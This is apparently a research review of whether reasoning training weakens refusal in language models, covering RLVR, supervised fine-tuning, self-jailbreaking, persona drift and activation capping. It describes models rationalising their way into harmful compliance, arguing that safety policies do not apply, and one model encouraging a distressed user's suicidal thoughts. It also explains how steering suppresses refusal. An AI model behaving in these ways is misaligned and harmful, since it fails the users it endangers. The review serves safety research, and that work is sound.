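If one of the eight answers had been a refusal, it would have scored 0 and become less likely, like any other wrong answer. But models almost never refuse to solve an algebra problem, so a mathematics batch contains practically no refusals to penalise. It also contains no harmful requests. If one were included, the program would have no correct answer to look for, so all eight replies would score 0. Every score would then equal the mean, so training on that request would make neither refusing nor complying more likely.

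Any loss of refusal must therefore come from generalisation. The same weights produce solutions to mathematics problems and replies to harmful requests, so a change that improves the solutions can also alter the replies.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many versions of RLVR also penalise the model for moving away from the model it started as. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* gives the objective as

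J = E[f(x, Y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here f is 1 if the answer Y to problem x is correct and 0 otherwise, π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty mostly discourages changes that earn no reward. In the example, a model that goes from 25% to 100% correct by abandoning the wrong method diverges from the starting model by ln(1/0.25), or 1.39. The study trained its 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, so the penalty would be 0.0014, while the reward would rise by 0.75.

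The penalty is based on divergence on the training problems, here mathematics, so it protects refusal only if a model that stays close to its starting point on mathematics also stays close on harmful requests. Yan and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, without reinforcement learning, and measured each one's divergence from its starting model at eight checkpoints. The correlation between this divergence and the change in harmful responses was 0.89 and 0.70 in two models, 0.13 in another and −0.80 in the last. Correlations from eight checkpoints are rough, but these vary too much for divergence on mathematics to be a dependable guide to safety.

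### A theory of why RLVR might preserve safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* offers a mathematical argument that RLVR need not weaken safety. It treats each answer as following one of a finite set of token paths, and assumes that every path r has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of being safe, s(r). The policy that maximises the objective then reweights the starting model's paths:

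p*(r) = p_ref(r) · w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

The average safety on that prompt changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. The covariance would be non-zero if, for example, unsafe code passed a programming test more often than safe code. On a harmful request where no reply can earn a reward, w is the same for every path, so the optimal policy behaves exactly like the starting model.

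The proof optimises each prompt separately, as if the model could change its behaviour on one prompt without affecting any other. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts. The theorem therefore shows that RLVR gives no direct incentive to comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't cover generalisation from one kind of prompt to another, which is the only way training on mathematics could weaken refusal.

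The paper also gives a bound for cases where safety and success are not independent. The change in average safety is at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of how far the trained model is from its starting point. For the model that goes from 25% to nearly 100% correct, χ² is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 and the bound is 1.73. Average safety lies between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than 1 anyway, and the bound rules nothing out in this example.

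### Harmful responses before and after RLVR

The paper compares six RLVR models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Five were trained on mathematics and one on programming. The researchers also tested two models that learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails, and used a classifier to judge the responses. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

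The table gives each model's rates, calculated from the published results for the five benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted by its number of prompts. "Instruct" marks a finished chat model.

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 26.0% | 28.6% |
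| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before RLVR and so had little refusal behaviour to lose. The other four RLVR models became slightly more harmful. Three of these started as chat models and are the most relevant here because they had already learned to refuse. Their rates of harmful responses rose by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points.

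The rise of 4.0 points is more than three standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It comes entirely from BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The combined rate on the other four benchmarks hardly changed. These figures show that RLVR damaged safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but they don't support the claim that it leaves a chat model's safety untouched.

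The supervised models also improved far more at mathematics. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3% before training and 16.7% after RLVR, while the two supervised versions scored 53.3% and 60.0%. RLVR may have preserved most of the model's refusal because it changed the model so little. A fairer comparison would train the RLVR and supervised versions until they solved the same number of problems.

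### Self-jailbreaking after reinforcement learning

By contrast, Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking, in which a model's own reasoning leads it to comply with harmful requests, both in distilled models and in models they describe as trained only with reinforcement learning. Only two of their nine models are in the second group, and one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, started from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, according to a footnote. Distillation could have weakened its refusal before reinforcement learning began. In that case, a penalty for moving away from the starting model would have helped preserve the unsafe behaviour.

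The case against RLVR alone therefore depends on UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which was trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Yong and Bach list its starting point only as Qwen3, which comes in both base and chat versions. If the training started from a base model that had never learned to refuse, the comparison is much weaker evidence.

The studies also tested their models differently. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* omits the usual chat template and ends its prompt by asking the model to think step by step. Zhao and colleagues found that removing template tokens lowers refusal in chat models, so this prompt may make the starting models look less safe and the later decline look smaller. Yong and Bach used each developer's recommended settings.

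Their scoring was also stricter. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, while the other study's classifier ignored vague or minimal answers. Both studies tested s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to at least 60% of requests in their study and 44% in the other.

Despite these differences, both studies found that supervised training on reasoning traces greatly weakens refusal. Their results conflict only on reinforcement learning. The evidence there is small increases in three chat models that learned little and a large increase in one model whose starting point is uncertain.

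### A change before the first word of reasoning

The clearest sign that training changes a model's disposition comes from s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised training on about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems. Yong and Bach compared the two models along the compliance direction they had taken from the original Qwen model. At the last token of the StrongReject prompts, the Qwen model's compliance score was strongly negative and s1.1-7B's was strongly positive. The two models diverged in the later layers.

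At that token, the model has not yet written any of its trace, so the difference cannot be due to a signal that faded or a request that lost attention during the reasoning. Imitation is also an unlikely cause, because Yong and Bach searched the training data for phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The model seems to have generalised from solving problems to complying with harmful requests.

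It is less clear whether the change is specific to harmful requests. Training might have raised the compliance score on all requests, because a model that has solved each of 1,000 training problems may be more willing to attempt anything. Measuring the score on harmless requests would show whether it did. A general willingness to answer would still fit the reasoning-training explanation, since the training would have taught the model to complete tasks without teaching it anything about harm.

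Any explanation of the shift must also fit the finding in *SafeChain* that distilled models gave almost only safe responses when their trace was empty. Yong and Bach's explanation is that a model cannot self-jailbreak if it doesn't think. But many harmful answers had no rationalisation behind them, and an empty trace prevented nearly all of those too. A better explanation may be that training makes the model likely to begin a compliant trace, which has no effect when the trace is forced to be empty.

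### What supervised training on mathematics does to refusal

In controlled experiments on supervised training, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. They then measured the compliance rate on 300 harmful requests. The table gives the average change across the eight models.

| Training data | Average change in compliance rate (points) |
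|---|---|
| MATH401 (arithmetic, answers without steps) | +0.9 |
| MATH500 (problems with worked solutions) | +1.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems with worked solutions) | +5.0 |
| GSM8K with longer traces, shortcuts removed | +1.8 |
| GSM8K with longer traces, shortcuts added | +14.9 |

The changes after training on MATH401 and MATH500 are too small to distinguish from zero. The average rise after training on GSM8K is about two and a half standard errors, judging by how much the models vary, and individual results range from a slight fall to a rise of 14.2 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that harder problems do more damage, but the datasets also differ in size. GSM8K has more than 7,400 problems, each used three times in training. The other two have about 400 and 500, each used seven times. Training on GSM8K therefore involved at least six times as many examples in total as training on either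 of the others.

To test whether exposure to mathematical text alone could cause the rise in compliance, the researchers kept the GSM8K problems but replaced each question with one the model could answer by copying from the text. The compliance rate fell by 0.05 points after training on the copying task and rose by 5.27 points after training on the real problems. So the worked solutions seem to matter, although the copied answers are also much shorter and give the model less text to learn from.

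The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to length. GPT-4o-mini rewrote a set of long traces into two versions of similar length. One contained shortcuts such as looking for confirmation of a first idea, relying on familiar patterns and settling for following only part of an instruction, and the other had these shortcuts removed. The version with shortcuts did more damage in seven of the eight models. Without the shortcuts, compliance fell in five models, and most of the average rise came from Mixtral-8x7B, whose rate rose by 29.2 points.

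This is good evidence that the content of the training traces matters more than their length. It also suggests a more specific version of the reasoning-training explanation, in which a model that learns to accept convenient conclusions in mathematics does the same with harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user means well.

Yan and colleagues looked for a cause in individual neurons. They reworded harmful requests so that the models would refuse them, then selected the neurons whose activity rose most. Setting these neurons to zero raised the compliance rate by an average of 13.3 points and cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Doing the same to random neurons lowered the compliance rate by 2.2 points and mathematics accuracy by 7.3. If safety and mathematics depend on some of the same neurons, training on mathematics can disturb refusal even when the data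 contain nothing harmful. All of these experiments used supervised training, so they don't show that RLVR has the same effect.

### Limits on response length during training

Training might also weaken control by teaching a model to write longer traces. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* tests this for formatting instructions rather than refusal. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using different limits on response length. A response over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit encouraged shorter reasoning.

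| Maximum response length in training | All constraints followed | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The paper describes a consistent decline in instruction-following as the training token limit rises, but the result at 4,000 tokens is slightly better than at 2,000. Even the gap between the highest and lowest results, 80 and 60 of 420 problems, is a little under two standard errors. Models trained with a higher limit probably also wrote longer traces in the test, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of what they learned from the effect of trace length on any decline.

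Another experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of reward matters. The base model Qwen2.5-7B followed all the constraints on 16.0% of problems. This fell to 7.9% after supervised training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers added a small reward for using the proper reasoning markers, the rate fell only to 14.5%. The extra reward was unrelated to the constraints in the test, so training the model to follow one kind of instruction about form apparently helped it keep following others. But the extra reward made little difference in the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which followed few constraints to begin with.

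### What 50 safety examples can prevent

A small change to the training data might protect refusal during reasoning training. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the roughly 1,000 problems used for s1.1-7B and repeated the training from the original Qwen chat model. The compliance rate on StrongReject was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety examples, and the model did no worse at mathematics and science. For a Llama model given the same training, the rate was 8.1% with the safety examples and 81.7% without them.

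The safety examples were part of the training from the start, so they prevented the loss of refusal rather than reversing it. Yin and colleagues did reverse it, with 700 examples, in models that had finished reasoning training. Together, the results suggest that reasoning training leaves the ability to refuse largely intact but changes how readily the model uses it.

The limit of 500 reasoning tokens was the same with and without the safety examples, so length alone cannot explain why the original s1.1-7B complied so often. This does not rule out dilution, because a stronger refusal signal could survive the same amount of weakening. For example, if the signal starts at 4 and loses 2 during the trace, it falls below a refusal threshold of 3 and the model complies. If training raises the starting value to 6, the same loss leaves the signal at 4 and the model refuses. The safety examples also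 lowered the compliance score at the end of the prompt, so at least part of their effect occurs before the reasoning begins.

The examples made the model less likely to act on rationalisations, but it still wrote them in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers.

The 50 training examples may also have changed how the model opens its trace. In the published traces, s1.1-7B opens with what it needs to figure out, while the protected model opens with what the user is asking. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, in distilled models, the first kind of opening usually led to compliance and the second to refusal. A few traces don't establish a pattern, but forcing the protected model to use the old opening would test whether the training examples taught it much more than a new first sentence.

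### Deliberative alignment and its limits

The 50 examples came from STAR-1. In its traces, a model identifies the type of harm in a request, recalls the relevant safety policy and explains why the request breaks it. This approach follows OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model creates training examples by reasoning about requests with the policy in its prompt. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt, so the model being trained has to learn its content. Later, during reinforcement learning, a judge model given the policy scores the answers.

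Deliberative alignment rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, which training on mathematics problems cannot do. If a model gives eight responses to a harmful request, two of them refusals, and the judge scores each refusal 1 and each harmful answer 0, GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of 1.73, and they become more likely. Whether reinforcement learning weakens refusal therefore depends on what the training rewards.

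Later work shows that policy reasoning has limits. On WildJailbreak, which includes attacks, the protected version of s1.1-7B still complied with 19.7% of requests. The protected Llama model complied with 24.6%, and Yong and Bach report 21.4% for training on all of STAR-1, so more examples of the same kind may not help much. Compliance was 11.3% with Peng and colleagues' method, which teaches models to recover from misleading openings.

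A model can also learn a policy and then argue that it does not apply. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, the rule-trained models usually did this in their harmful answers. Retraining on policy reasoning can even make a fairly safe model less safe, as it did when Ri and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1.

Training on policy reasoning may also change where refusal appears inside a model, which makes it harder to compare the model before and after training. Among models of 8 or 9 billion parameters trained on the same requests, those that learn to refuse from written reasoning tend to develop a different refusal direction from those that learn from plain answers or preferences. The parts of the model that contribute most to refusal can also change, in some cases from attention heads to the feed-forward layers that process each token separately. A low reading along a chat model's refusal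 direction may therefore mean that the reasoning model represents refusal differently, and only its answers can show whether it has stopped refusing.

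## Evidence on drift away from the assistant persona

Yong and Bach found that reasoning training made s1.1-7B more compliant before it began its trace. That could be called a change of character, but it happened in training. The persona drift explanation is about a change during reasoning, in which a long stretch of text unlike an assistant's reply moves the model away from its assistant character and so weakens refusal. This can explain harmful answers only if refusal depends on the character, the trace moves the model away from it, and the move comes before the harmful answer and helps cause it.

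The underlying theory comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains, and whether models treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking or as a computation that helps produce the Assistant's reply. In the second case, a trace could be out of character from its first word, without any drift.

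One of their observations fits the explanation poorly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for producing a biological weapon, with no user or assistant turns, and it always changed the subject. Some safety behaviour can therefore persist even when the text looks nothing like an assistant's reply.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

To build the axis, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and hive minds, and had each model answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. A judge model picked out the responses that fully adopted the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of those responses. They then took the mean over all roles and subtracted it from the model's average activation when it answered the same questions as itself:

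v = μ_assistant − μ_roles

This direction is the Assistant Axis, and a response's position on it is the component of its average activation along v. A high value means the model is close to its default character. The direction along which the roles differ most is similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so none of the models wrote reasoning traces.

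### Drift over turns of conversation

To look for drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. All three models tested moved far from the assistant end of the axis in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, but they drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations. The results were similar with three different models playing the user.

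Coding conversations did not produce drift, which suggests that length alone does not cause it. In a further analysis, the meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position at its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a slow build-up, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

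A reasoning trace contains no new user messages, so the model's own text would have to cause any drift. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions kept models near the assistant end of the axis. Many traces on harmful requests read like technical planning, which may be closer to these messages than to therapy. If so, models should move little along the axis during such traces.

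Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt in these conversations, so the drift can't be due to declining attention to one. Earlier work they cite gives that explanation for the fading of personas set by a system prompt.

### Position on the axis and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues then tested whether models far from the assistant end are more likely to give harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 conversation openings, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model's position on its first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, or 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

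Distance from the assistant persona does not fully explain the harmful answers, since the demon role gave more of them than the angel role, though both are about equally far from the assistant. The instruction to play the role also stayed in the conversation, so it could have caused both the distance and the harmful answers.

For a causal test, the researchers limited how far activations could fall along the axis, a method they call activation capping. With v scaled to length 1 and a floor τ, the rule is

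h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5, the rule raises an activation's component of 3 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. On attacks that give the model a harmful persona, capping cut harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

Capping also worked in a case of gradual drift. In one simulated conversation, Llama moved away from the assistant end of the axis as a distressed user grew attached to it, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that the axis affects harmful behaviour in conversation, but single conversations cannot show how often drift causes harm.

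When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still answered but redirected the reply towards something harmless. The axis may therefore affect how harmless replies are in general more than whether models refuse.

### A compliant persona in two chat models

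Zhong and Li (2026) tested the link between persona and refusal more directly in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between a model's activations under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. They added this direction at layer 20 while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered the StrongReject requests. In further runs, they removed the direction at one layer.

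| Intervention | Llama, requests refused | Qwen, requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

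Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls, in a narrow band of late layers, whether a refusal the model has already computed reaches its answer. The results at layers 18 and 20 provide little evidence about this. Layer 18 comes before the steering, so removing the direction there could not have undone the steering, and removing it at layer 20 cancels the steering as soon as it enters. The result at layer 22 is better evidence, because the model had already processed the added direction for two layers and removing it still restored most refusals.

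Under steering, 56.2% of Llama's responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42.2% complied, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. The steering direction may also represent willingness to comply rather than a whole character, given the instructions used to derive it.

The study also found that the refusal direction had a cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, so moving 10 units along the axis would change the refusal component by only about 1.2 or 0.6 units. Drift would therefore not directly cause dilution. It could still suppress refusal in later layers, since the compliant persona did so despite being only weakly related to the refusal direction.

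The compliant persona was also nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis (0.10 and 0.13). A model can therefore become more compliant without becoming less like an assistant, so the shift in s1.1-7B may not be a move away from the assistant persona. Neither of the models Zhong and Li tested was a reasoning model.

### Long coding sessions

In a coding agent's session, as in a reasoning trace, the model itself writes much of the text. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ContextEcho* how the record of such a session changes a model's manner. They took a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps, paused it at 12 points and asked 23 models questions about themselves, such as which programming language they liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

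In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after equally long filler, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Across 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first point measured and declined mildly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. The size of the shift varies widely among recent models, with a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

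This finding can be reconciled with the slight drift that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations, because they measured activations during the coding replies, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject and asked personal questions. The size of the shift is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of only 0.165 points, and five judges together put it at about 1% of the scale. A model that names a favourite programming language does not necessarily become more willing to do harm, and the study did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

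### Reasoning models given other personas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, ten personas built from standard personality traits and tested them on harmful requests in eight areas. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave harmful answers in 17.9% of cases and QwQ-32B in 15.2%. With only a short description of the persona, the rates were 21.5% and 23.3%. Adding harmless example dialogues lowered them to 14.3% and 7.3%.

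These averages do not show how much harm the personas caused. In Peng and colleagues' tests, which used different requests and scoring, the same distilled model gave unsafe answers to 27.8% of requests with no persona. The ranking of personas is more informative. The profiles that were most dangerous in ordinary chat models were generally the most dangerous here too, so reasoning did not remove the influence of personas on refusal.

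The persona was in place before the trace began, so the experiment cannot reveal drift. An early decision would explain the result equally well, and so would self-jailbreaking if the persona gives the model convenient reasons to comply. Dilution and attention decay fit less well because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned for much longer than QwQ-32B, yet the two had similar rates of harm. Li and colleagues found more recall of safety policy and more self-correction in QwQ-32B's traces, but they relied on simple pattern matching and call this finding exploratory.

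They also used steering to impose personas. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a conscientious and agreeable persona produced harmful answers in 60.0% of cases, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona and 25.6% for a manipulative, narcissistic and callous one. Lu and colleagues found conscientiousness among the traits closest to the assistant, so if assistant-like personas simply refused more, the conscientious persona should have produced fewer harmful answers than the others. However, the steering was strong and increased harmful answers even for the neutral persona. In QwQ-32B, the same method produced harmful answers in 9.3% of cases overall, with little difference between personas.

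Yamaguchi and colleagues imposed opening sentences that present the request as either the model's own question or a user's. These sentences also act at the start of the trace, so they cannot reveal drift either.

### What a direct test would measure

No published study appears to have tracked a reasoning model's position on the Assistant Axis while it reasons about harmful requests. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It computed directions for eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, and measured each token's component along them while four models answered multiple-choice questions. The component for interpreting the problem was largest at the start of a response, and the one for committing to an answer was largest at the end. These measurements were not clearly better at predicting correct answers than measurements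 along random directions.

Persona readings can therefore change during a trace even when nothing has gone wrong. A test of drift would need to compare traces at the same stage and include random directions as a control.

Researchers would need to rebuild the axis for a reasoning model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) shows that a direction computed from a model's thoughts can steer it differently from one computed from its responses. In one example about giving in to social pressure, the model gave in when steered with the direction from thoughts but still declined when steered with the direction from responses. Researchers should therefore build one axis from reasoning traces and another from answers. They should also measure the model's position only at tokens it writes, because small experiments in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggest that its position while reading a user's message mostly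 reflects the user.

The main measurement would sample many traces for each of several harmful requests that the model refuses about half the time. If persona drift weakens refusal, traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance should start at similar positions on the axis, and the compliant ones should then move away from the assistant end before their refusal score falls. If the two groups already differed at the first token, that would suggest the outcome was set early. If the model stopped refusing without any change in position, drift along this axis could not be the cause.

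Researchers could separate the effects of length and style by giving the model traces of equal length, some written as an assistant considering a user's request and others as private notes on the same material. If only length matters, refusal should weaken equally in both. They could also pause a trace, copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model an unrelated question about itself, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. This would help show whether the rest of the assistant persona has changed too.

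Correlations alone would not show that drift causes harmful compliance, so the test also needs activation capping. Researchers would cap activations only during the trace in one run, and only during the answer in another, with the trace held fixed. If drift is the cause, capping during the trace should restore refusal more than an equally large change along a random direction, without making the model refuse harmless requests. The floor for the capped activations would have to come from ordinary traces, because a floor taken from answers might disturb all reasoning. Detecting a fall in compliance from 60% to 50% with 80% probability would take about 390 independent traces in each condition, and more if several traces come from the same request.
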